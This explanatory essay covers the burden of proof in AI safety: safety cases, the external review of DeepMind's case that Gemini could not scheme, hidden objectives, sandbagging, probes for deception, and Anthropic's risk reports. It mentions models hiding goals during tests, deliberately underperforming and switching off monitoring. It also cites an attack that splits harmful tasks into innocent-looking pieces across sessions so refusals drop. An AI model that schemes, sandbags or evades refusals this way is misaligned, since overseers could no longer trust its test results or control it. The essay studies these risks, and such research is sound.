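AI safety researchers assume that people can find a way to control machines more intelligent than themselves. In *I'm an AI expert*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2023) says that anyone who believes this has to prove it. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he reports that he knows of no published proof, or even rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. He says computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is unsolvable before they spend resources on it.

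"The control problem is solvable" is an existential claim, meaning that it is true if some method of control exists. One working method would prove it, so it is reasonable to ask believers for one. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible, and Yampolskiy goes much further than asking for a proof. He also needs evidence for his views that AI is very likely uncontrollable and that, without an effective safety programme, disaster is almost guaranteed.

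His comparison with computer science is also weaker than it looks. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers still prove that particular programs stop. Similarly, a developer might show that one limited system is controllable without a theorem about all possible machines, and the hospital needs only that narrower result.

### Safety cases and defeaters

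Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often meet this kind of burden with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain its three parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system, the *evidence* is facts that people can trust, such as test results, and the *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

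The hospital's developer might claim that the agent sends the wrong patient's records in fewer than one message in 100,000. The argument could be that the agent can open only the records of the patient whose email it is answering. The evidence would include the code that enforces this restriction and the results of attempts to get around it.

A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. In this case, a patient might forward an email thread that contains another patient's name and number, and the agent might open the wrong file. The developer can then change the agent, find evidence that it handles such threads correctly, or weaken the claim. If none of this removes the doubt, the developer should say how serious it is and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Looking for defeaters is similar to Popper's severe testing, except that people test the reasoning as well as the system.

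A safety argument that depends on many components needs very high confidence in each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its conclusion depended on all seven of its components. If the components are independent, a developer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70 per cent. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence than a single chain.

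AI also makes the evidence harder to collect. An aircraft's designers specify what each part should do, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues point out that a company may also build its product on someone else's model, whose owner can change it without notice. Such a change could make the hospital's safety case out of date.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that many AI safety cases rely on: that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't do harm with it, and that testers will notice warning signs before a model becomes dangerous. An outside review of a real safety case cast doubt on both.

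### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. This is an *inability argument*, so it doesn't require the harder task of showing that the model's goals are good.

Let H mean "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S mean "it is as good at stealth as the most skilled people" and A mean "it has enough situational awareness", which is roughly knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. The argument then runs:

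H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

The argument is that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, and Gemini lacks at least one of them, so it can't cause such harm. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stood in for the two abilities. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to challenge the premises or what the terms mean.

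*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, describes a review that six people worked on for about a day a week over three months, with little help from DeepMind. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who have built a safety case and want it to succeed.

They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have in use. DeepMind said the case covered internal deployment, but did not say which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model or for what. The case also lacked an expiry condition, although developers are trying to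 increase situational awareness because it makes AI products more useful.

The premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth is a universal statement, so one counterexample can refute it. The reviewers offered two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth.

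Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so of the two, only CrowdStrike's is a counterexample by their definition. It shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A scheming model might make such a change on purpose, though CrowdStrike's case doesn't show that Google's checks would miss it. But DeepMind supported its premise with little more than a short comparison to human employees, whom oversight has usually kept from sabotaging the company unless they were exceptionally skilled. DeepMind would need to describe the checks on its model to make that comparison convincing.

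The reviewers also developed a *counter-case*, a structured argument against the safety case, which addressed DeepMind's use of tests. They thought the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was not reliably as stealthy as the best people on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of tasks, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.

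More fundamentally, DeepMind had not shown that Gemini wasn't *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A poor result is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability being tested, so the possibility of sandbagging weakens Righetti's rule that a model which fails is probably safe. The reviewers present no evidence that Gemini was sandbagging, but they argue that tests of behaviour alone can't give enough assurance when a mistake could be so serious.

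The critics judged DeepMind's safety case as a basis for releasing a model, but admit that DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They also praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and say that its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. The explicit argument was much easier to criticise than a bare assurance that Gemini was safe would have been.

### The objection that nobody can meet the burden

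The main objection to a duty to demonstrate safety is that it might in practice be a ban if the best public safety cases fall short. People who certify bridges and children's toys already know roughly what a safe one looks like, but nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. Miotti and Wasil themselves concede that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has also said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

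Miotti and Wasil could accept this consequence and reply that companies shouldn't build a very dangerous technology until someone can show that it is safe. But that reply assumes that the technology is very dangerous, which many developers deny. It also doesn't help a regulator decide which of two models is less risky.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why some safety claims are hard to support. Suppose one model has an objective that it conceals whenever it is tested, and another model has no such objective. Both can produce the same test record, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tests give no evidence about which model the developer has.

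The argument is sound for a model that conceals perfectly. A model that occasionally slips up would leave a different record if testers looked long enough, so a clean record would be some evidence of safety. How much depends on how good models are at recognising tests. Wasil and colleagues already had evidence in 2024 that models could sometimes do this, and they expected more powerful models to be better at it.

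Seth and Sankarapu don't reject testing in general. They distinguish claims that behavioural tests can support from claims that also need *mechanistic evidence*, meaning evidence about the computations inside the model:

| Type of claim | Behavioural tests | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or on how far a system's reliability drops under specified conditions | Sufficient | Not needed |
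| The model has a certain ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The second row fits Popper's asymmetry, since one demonstration proves that a model has an ability. The first row is a safety claim that testing can support, because it specifies what to measure and under what conditions. So the burden of proof is heavier for some developers than for others. A bank can measure whether its loan program treats two groups differently on a representative set of applications. The bank should still have to do this, even though nobody can prove that an advanced AI has no hidden objective.

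For the claims in the last two rows, Seth and Sankarapu recommend looking inside the model. A *linear probe* is a simple program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. In one experiment they cite, these probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. At 95 per cent, an honest response is about twenty times as likely as a deceptive one to pass the probe (0.99/0.05 ≈ 20), so passing is real evidence of honesty, even when the model's behaviour might give none. But the researchers had staged the deception, and a probe may work less well on kinds of deception that nobody has thought to stage.

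In Seth and Sankarapu's view, the best objection to their proposal is that regulators might replace unreliable evidence from behaviour with unreliable evidence from inside the model. They therefore want three lines of evidence to agree. A probe would detect the relevant activity, and researchers would disable parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changes and compare the model before and after its safety training. Outside investigators would repeat each check and publish the result even if it failed. Outsiders still cannot do some of this securely on the largest models.

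They also say they would change their minds if, for example, within two or three years testers were routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models. This makes their argument testable, and few participants in this debate do the same for theirs.

### Proof instead of testing

The objection would be much weaker if developers could prove safety mathematically. Suppose engineers prove that the hospital's agent can send a record only to the email address stored for that patient. The proof covers every possible message, including those no tester would think of, which no number of passed tests can do.

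Wasil and colleagues describe several ways to use proofs. For some models, researchers can already prove that a small change to the input won't change the output. A developer could require *proof-carrying code*, which is code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. People could then run code written by an AI without trusting the AI or understanding every line, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. More ambitious researchers hope to design powerful systems that have guarantees from the start, instead of training a model and then trying to understand it. In 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety for the most advanced models.

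A proof guarantees safety in practice only if its assumptions about the world are true. If a clerk has typed in the wrong email address, the hospital's agent will send the blood results to a stranger even though the theorem is still true. The engineers have also assumed that the computer runs the program as written and that nobody has tampered with the list of addresses. They have to check these assumptions by observation, which has its usual limits. A proof can greatly reduce what people need to test, but it can never establish the whole safety claim.

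Engineers must also find a statement whose truth would be evidence of safety before they try to prove it, as Wasil and colleagues explain. "Sends records only to the stored address" is easy to state precisely, but "never deceives anyone" is not, because deception depends on what the model believes, and researchers have barely begun to express that in mathematics. Better tools for finding proofs won't help much until researchers can express it.

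### Two decisions at Anthropic

Developers have had to act without proofs. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker Level 2 Standard. The stricter standard aims to stop people from stealing the model or using it to develop, for example, chemical or nuclear weapons. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for these protections, but couldn't rule out that it had. Anthropic called the move a "precautionary and provisional action" in its announcement, which is quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

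Miotti and Wasil had complained that companies with responsible scaling policies treat a model as safe until somebody shows that it is dangerous. Here a company with such a policy did the reverse, at least for this threshold. But failing to show safety led to extra protection rather than a halt, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had shown safety. It also announced that it had ruled out the need for Level 4. The Obsolete article points out that Anthropic's policy at the time didn't publicly define Level 4, although the company had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching Level 3. Anthropic replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 version. Outsiders still had no published standard for checking the claim.

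By 2026 Anthropic was publishing much longer arguments. An early version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about *misalignment*, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend, into eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour generally.

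Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It says each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a model that is good at hiding its aims could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists related doubts among the report's limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

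METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism because methods that would lead to a finding of low risk either way provide little evidence that the risk is low.

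Whether Anthropic passed the review depends on who bears the burden of proof. It passed if critics must show a danger, since METR found no high risk, but it failed if Anthropic must demonstrate safety to a standard that would rule out misalignment.

The review also shows why it matters who controls the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions, but placing the burden of proof on a developer works better when the developer can't veto the reviewers' findings.

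An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. This time METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

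## The case for holding both sides to the same standard

METR's reviewers did not find a high risk in Anthropic's models, but they could not rule one out. Either side can claim such a result as support by placing the burden of proof on the other. Some people in the debate think neither side should be assumed right by default, because "it will be safe" and "it will be a disaster" are both claims about the world that need evidence.

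### Häggström on the misuse of Popper

Olle Häggström made this argument in February 2017, in an essay about a habit he calls *vulgopopperianism*. Vulgopopperians know Popper's philosophy moderately well and like the example "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. When two hypotheses compete, they find a similar asymmetry that puts almost the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike. They then assume the hypothesis they prefer is true until someone conclusively proves the other.

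Häggström admires Popper but considers the swans a highly idealised example. In most real disputes, the difference in what could refute each side is nowhere near as clear. He has seen the habit among people who deny climate change, and he wrote the essay because he thought he had seen it again in Dubhashi and Lappin, his colleagues in Gothenburg. They had attacked his book *Here Be Dragons* at a seminar in May 2016.

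By his account, the three of them agreed that intelligence arises from physical processes and that evolution did not reach the upper limit with the human brain. Some arrangement of matter would therefore be far more intelligent than we are. They disagreed about whether people could build one soon. Häggström states the options as two hypotheses:

- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard. Barring extreme luck, human technology will not attain it by 2100.
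- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy. It is within reach by 2100 if technological progress continues unhampered.

Häggström initially finds neither hypothesis obviously more plausible, so he would ask both sides equally for evidence. A vulgopopperian who dislikes H2 can instead treat designs for a superintelligence as black swans and hold that H1 stands until somebody refutes it by building one. Häggström says his colleagues argued very much like this. When he or others cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware, his colleagues dismissed it as soon as one possible complication was mentioned.

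Häggström then imagines an opposite vulgopopperian, "O.V.", who dislikes H1. O.V. reasons that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be an obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that no method of finding a design beats blind search through an astronomical number of candidates. Until someone identifies such an obstacle, O.V. takes H2 for granted and dismisses H1 as a mere logical possibility. Häggström thinks this view is exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues'.

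O.V. makes an assumption that the swan example doesn't need. A project can be out of reach because of many ordinary difficulties, even if no one can prove that any single obstacle rules it out. But his opponents also have to assume that if superintelligence were attainable by 2100, someone would already have built it or come close.

The swan example also fits H1 better than Häggström suggests. H1 amounts to the claim that every way of building a superintelligence before 2100 will fail, and one success would refute it. The vulgopopperian's mistake is to treat a refutable hypothesis as true because nobody has refuted it. Popper gave a theory credit only for surviving severe tests, and H1 would pass such a test only if people seriously tried to build a superintelligence and failed. H2 can gain support before anyone builds a superintelligence, and it has done so since 2017, as AI has learned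 one difficult skill after another.

### The collider and the hunch

The quarrel continued on Facebook, where someone asked Dubhashi whether H2 might be worth considering, even if improbable, because so much was at stake. He replied sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the non-zero probability that a black hole would appear at CERN, the physics laboratory, and destroy the world.

Häggström answered that physicists had good arguments for dismissing the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined this possibility in detail. Part of their argument was that particles from space strike very dense stars with even more energy. If such collisions produced dangerous black holes, those stars would not have survived as long as they have. Häggström knew of no comparable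 work on superintelligence, and thought that people who dismissed its danger had only a hunch.

Dubhashi then asked whether he had to compute the probability of every crazy scenario before he could call other things more pressing. That is a reasonable question, since nobody has time to do so. But Dubhashi and Lappin had claimed to know that the scenario was improbable, which is different from lacking the time to study it. A few lines later Dubhashi asked Häggström, "But where is your evidence?" He wanted evidence for H2 after declining to provide any for H1.

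Their published article is better than this exchange because it gives reasons for thinking superintelligence is far off. Those reasons look weaker now, but offering them was the right way to argue. The collider case shows that people who claim something is safe can meet the same demand. Nobody can prove by observation that the collider will never cause a disaster, but Giddings and Mangano found strong evidence that it won't.

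### From superintelligence to one system

Häggström was arguing about whether people can build a superintelligence, not whether it would be safe. H1 and H2 describe a single future, which nobody can sample. But testers can send the hospital's agent as many messages as they like, so Popper's asymmetry is as clear in this dispute as it is for swans.

Häggström's objection to winning by default still applies to both sides. The developer reasons like the vulgopopperian if she says there are no leaks because nobody has found one, and the critic reasons like O.V. if he says the agent will leak because nobody has proved it safe.

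But asking both for evidence doesn't mean treating their claims as equally likely at the start. "It never leaks" is a much bolder claim than its denial, because a single leak would make it false. If the two argue instead about whether the agent leaks more or less than once in 100,000 messages, neither claim has that logical advantage, and test results can count against either. Häggström's even-handed treatment suits this second dispute better.

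One participant in an online discussion of AI risk argues that the burden of proof depends on how confident a claim is. Anyone who puts the chance that AI will kill us at 90 per cent has to justify that number, and so does anyone who puts it below 5 per cent. Someone who says that we don't know has much less to justify. This rule is useful for forecasts like H1 and H2, and it explains why Barnett could fairly demand more from MIRI than from people who merely call for caution. It also applies to Barnett's own estimate of less than 20 per cent, though that is a less extreme claim.

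### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

MIRI (2024) announced that it wanted major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and readers discussed the plan at length on LessWrong, an online forum. Barnett complained that MIRI's theories of doom appeared unfalsifiable, which led to a dispute about what "unfalsifiable" means.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that nobody can properly call a theory unfalsifiable on its own. He wrote that falsifiability is a "symmetric two-place relation". In his view, calling theory X unfalsifiable means that X and some rival theory Y make the same predictions, so Y is just as unfalsifiable as X.

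He thinks this is the situation with AI, because MIRI's theories and the more hopeful ones predict the same things until it is basically too late. This is unfortunate for us, but it doesn't make MIRI's theories less plausible. Someone who rejects them as unfalsifiable should instead say that they found the theories improbable to begin with and don't expect any evidence to change their mind.

Another participant, Martin Randall, replied with two theories: "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". If Jesus returns tomorrow, the first theory is true and the second is false. If he doesn't, either theory could still be true. So observations over any limited time could refute the second theory but not the first.

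Kokotajlo answered that a return tomorrow presumably has some probability under the first theory and almost none under the second. Each day without a return is therefore slight evidence against the first theory, and enough such days would refute it or nearly refute it. But the strength of this evidence depends on the timetable. Suppose a believer gives a 10 per cent chance to a return in the next thousand years and 90 per cent to a later one. Someone who starts with even odds between the two theories and sees a thousand years pass without a return should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50 to about 47 per cent. Without a timetable, nobody can calculate how much the probability should change.

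Randall thought the two of them were using different definitions. Barnett had used the word in its ordinary sense, which is close to Popper's, so Randall thought it unfair to accuse him of misusing it. Randall would call two theories with the same predictions *indistinguishable*. Kokotajlo called this a very good point but said a strict reading would make even mainstream cosmological theories unfalsifiable. They allow a tiny probability that a brain forms by chance in empty space, with false memories of any possible observation. Randall replied that cosmologists can simply assume they aren't such brains.

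Randall uses the word "unfalsifiable" correctly. A statement can be unfalsifiable even if its denial is falsifiable, contrary to a claim made in a related discussion. Popper's example is "there are white ravens". But Kokotajlo is right about what to believe. If two theories give the same probability to everything we will see, our observations can't favour either one, whatever the theories' logical form. So an optimist can't claim that his own theory has passed a test that the theory of doom hasn't.

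Randall illustrated his point with MIRI's first blog post, from 2007. He took from it the predictions that an AI can make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought these predictions had aged very well but noted that they were unfalsifiable, because a chatbot without charisma would not show that no AI can be charismatic. One success would confirm such a prediction, but it wouldn't favour MIRI over today's optimists, most of whom also expect AI to be very capable.

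Kokotajlo does think it is useful to ask who makes falsifiable claims. Fortune-tellers and pundits often avoid predictions that differ from what their listeners already expect, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. This is a reason to trust some people more than others, but the comparison has to include the optimists. Kokotajlo thinks MIRI does better at this than the average intellectual, but not as well as some other people who worry about AI.

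### The fire and the dog

The discussion of *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, another LessWrong post, includes a parable on the same theme. A dog sits in a burning room. One observer says the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and brighter, and the dog will burn to death. Others say the fire will go out. As the flames spread, the others accept that the room will get hotter and brighter but still expect the dog to survive somehow, and they complain that the first observer has no testable prediction.

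The commenter who drew this lesson from a cartoon thinks pessimists about AI are in the observer's position. About a decade earlier, he says, they had predicted that general-purpose AI would probably arrive within our lifetimes, that it would act as an agent rather than a tool, and that companies would race to build it at the expense of safety. Many people disagreed then. Now that optimists accept much of this, the two sides no longer differ in what they expect to see next. So if optimists call the pessimists' theory unfalsifiable, pessimists can fairly say the same of the optimists' theory.

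The parable shows that a forecaster can run out of distinctive predictions because other people have come to accept the earlier ones, and it would be perverse to hold that against him. How much those earlier successes support his final prediction is a separate question, since he could be right that the fire will grow and wrong about the dog. Another participant pointed out that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast human-level AI in the 1990s, and the commenter agreed that they deserve even more credit than Yudkowsky.

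The parable also makes its last step look easy, because everybody knows what fire does to dogs. The two sides dispute whether very capable AI will kill people. A critic in the discussion preferred to compare the pessimists to a prophet who announces the wrath of God. The critic would want to see a miracle or some other sign before repenting, because otherwise people would often have sold all their possessions for nothing. The commenter agreed that the crux was which comparison fits AI better. Settling that requires evidence about how AI systems acquire their aims, which neither story provides.

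### How an irrefutable claim can lose support

The critic's request for a sign suggests a way forward, because a sign can be evidence without being proof. Suppose that a new AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Researchers look for a warning sign, such as an attempt to switch off its own monitoring. They would see the sign 40 per cent of the time if the system is dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it is safe. Among 200 such systems, half of them dangerous, the results would on average be:

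| Result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign seen | 40 | 10 | 40/50 = 80% |
| No sign seen | 60 | 90 | 60/150 = 40% |

If the researchers see no sign, they should therefore lower the probability of danger from 50 to 40 per cent. In symbols, with D for "dangerous" and N for "no sign seen":

P(D | N) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

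Neither result contradicts the claim that the system is dangerous, since most dangerous systems in this example show no sign, but the claim still loses support. If the researchers looked for five different signs, each independent of the others and just as informative, and saw none, the probability that the system is dangerous would fall to about 12 per cent, and no number of further results like these would bring it to zero.

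The reverse is also true. The researchers will see the sign in a quarter of cases, which raises the probability to 80 per cent, and miss it in the other three quarters, which lowers it to 40. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 50 per cent, which is where they started, so nobody can expect to become more confident whatever happens.

Popper said that failed incantations could never lower the probability that a spell can summon the Devil. He was right if the spell's believers never say how likely each attempt is to work. But if they said that one attempt in ten would succeed, a hundred failures would be strong evidence against their claim. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues more broadly that people who sort claims into falsifiable and unfalsifiable ones want an easy answer, but that the ways evidence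 supports a claim are complicated.

### The numbers each side must supply

The calculation worked only because someone supplied the 40 per cent. Suppose the pessimist says after the test that a dangerous system would have hidden the sign, so that researchers would see it only 10 per cent of the time, as they would with a safe one. Then the sign's absence leaves the probability at 50 per cent. Barnett and colleagues complained about this. An unfalsifiable claim can lose support, but only if its author says beforehand how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true.

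She could go further and say that dangerous systems are so careful that they show the sign only 2 per cent of the time. The sign's absence would then slightly raise the probability of danger, to 52 per cent. But she would also have to treat the sign as evidence of safety, because a system that showed it would have only a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous. She can't switch between the 40 per cent and the 2 per cent depending on whether a system misbehaves.

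The optimist also has to commit himself in advance. If researchers see the sign and he then says that safe systems often show it, he has raised his 10 per cent estimate after the fact, and can dismiss the bad evidence as easily as the pessimist dismissed the good. Neither needs an exact figure. If the pessimist says only that a dangerous system would show the sign at least 30 per cent of the time, and both accept 10 per cent for a safe one, then not seeing the sign still lowers the probability of danger to 44 per cent or less.

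Some pessimists argue that they can't offer even that much. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's strategy considers the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it well enough. Researchers can test this only in simple simulated worlds. But those worlds may contain no people and no resources worth seizing, or may let the researchers prevent every simulated death by adding a simple penalty. The claim could therefore be true in the real world even if it is false in every world simple enough to test. If so, the lack of a successful test is not evidence for or against the claim, so the participant argues only that people shouldn't dismiss it as unfalsifiable.

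Another participant thinks equal treatment is a mistake because a danger can kill us whether or not anyone can describe it, but if nobody can describe a way to control advanced AI, we probably don't have one. This is a good reason to distrust a developer who claims to have a solution and can't explain it. But the participant assumes the problem is deep enough to need an explicit solution. Optimists think training an AI may be more like raising decent children, which parents do without a theory of how they do it. The participant's assumption needs evidence as much as the optimists' does.

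*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposes that both sides commit themselves in public. OpenAI would state what it can make its AI do or not do, clearly enough that nobody could deny a failure. The claim would have to be one on which optimists and MIRI disagree. A spectacular failure could persuade people to accept extreme safety measures, and a success would be real evidence that such measures are unnecessary. The post calls the idea extremely unrealistic, mostly because a company would gain nothing from the bet. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that people who fear AI needn't wait for OpenAI, since they can publish surprising predictions of their own.

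## What "safe" and "possible" must specify before either can be tested

Before people can test whether an AI system is safe, they have to agree on what evidence would settle the question. "The agent could leak a patient's records" and "the agent is safe" can each mean several different things, only some of which are testable. Critics and developers can both slip into treating evidence for a weak version of their claim as proof of a strong one.

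### Five versions of each claim

The critic's claim that the hospital's agent could leak has several possible meanings, each with a different negation. She may mean only that a leak is conceivable, or that some message would cause one, whether or not anybody ever sends it. Or she may be predicting that the agent will leak some day, that it will leak by a certain date, or that it leaks in more than a stated share of messages.

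| Version | Possibility claim | Safety claim | What would verify the possibility claim and refute the safety claim | What would refute the possibility claim and verify the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | The idea of a leak contains no contradiction | The idea of a leak is contradictory | A coherent description of a leak | A proof of the contradiction |
| Some input | Some message would make the agent leak | No message would make it leak | One such message | A check of every message, or a proof that covers them all |
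| Some day | The agent will leak some day | The agent will never leak | One leak | Nothing, while anyone can still run the agent |
| By a date | The agent will leak before 1 July 2027 | It will not leak before then | One leak before that date | The date passing without a leak |
| Rate | The agent leaks in more than one message in 100,000 | It leaks in at most one in 100,000 | A complete count; a large sample can only make it very probable | A complete count; a large sample can only make it very probable |

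Hardly anyone denies that a leak is conceivable, and no test can bear on that claim. This is the "mere logical possibility" that Dubhashi and Lappin complained about. If the agent will leak, then some message causes the leak, but a message that would cause a leak can exist without the agent ever leaking. It might be a page of gibberish that no patient will ever type. Finding that message proves that the agent can leak but shows very little about whether it will.

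Ten years without a leak would not refute the prediction that the agent will leak "some day", because it could still leak in the eleventh. Herley makes the same point about security warnings with no time limit. Adding a deadline makes the prediction testable, provided that someone would notice a leak if it happened.

To estimate how soon a failure will happen from its rate per message, we need to know how many messages the agent handles. At one leak in 100,000 messages, a hospital that receives 1,000 messages a day should expect a leak about every hundred days, and a clinic that receives ten a day should expect one about every 27 years. Their managers could accept the same rate and reasonably make different decisions.

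People who write about AI do confuse these versions. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs of almost any design will have certain potentially dangerous "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that his argument works much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

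The time period a claim covers matters just as much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12 per cent. Yet according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The two groups therefore disagree partly about when a catastrophe might happen.

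The word "safe" must be defined at least as carefully as "possible". One sample claim in the guide to safety cases by Lee and colleagues is that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This specifies a use and a setting, but not how much risk is acceptable. Another sample claim is that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on certain tests. That is easier to check, but it would be true even if both versions were equally dangerous.

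A safety claim must also specify what the system is. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* shows that agents which are safe separately can do harm together. It cites an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88 to 96 per cent of harmful tasks. When the experimenters split the tasks into innocent-looking pieces and gave them to separate sessions, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5 and 16.6 per cent. The claim that a model refuses harmful tasks could therefore be accurate for a single session but badly wrong for ten. A safety claim must also state whose harm counts, because a program that suits some people may harm others.

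### Finite, but too many to check

Even if the two sides settle on "no message makes this agent leak", the claim isn't strictly universal in Popper's sense, because it is about one named system. In section 13 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he distinguishes strict universality from what he calls *numerical* universality. His strict example is a law of physics about the minimum energy of all harmonic oscillators (things that vibrate in a regular way), wherever and whenever they exist. His numerical example is that nobody now living on Earth is taller than, say, eight feet.

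Given enough time, someone could measure everybody alive, so the statement about height is shorthand for a long list of statements about individuals, and Popper classes it with singular statements. No such list could replace the law about oscillators, because the law covers an unlimited number of things.

The safety claim about the hospital's agent is the same kind of claim as the one about people. If the agent accepts messages only up to a fixed length, there are finitely many possible messages, even if the claim replaces the agent's name with a complete description of its program. Checking every message, with every reply the agent might give, would prove the safety claim by observation.

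Nobody can do it, though. Developers call the word fragments that a model reads *tokens*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long, which is a page or two of text, is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about 4 × 10^106 by now, a negligible fraction of the roughly 10^5,000 possible prompts. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^1,000 made sense, 10^4,000 would be left. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that was harmless in one test may cause a leak in the next. *Pandora's Toolbox* treats the random choices as extra input, but that makes the list of inputs to test even longer.

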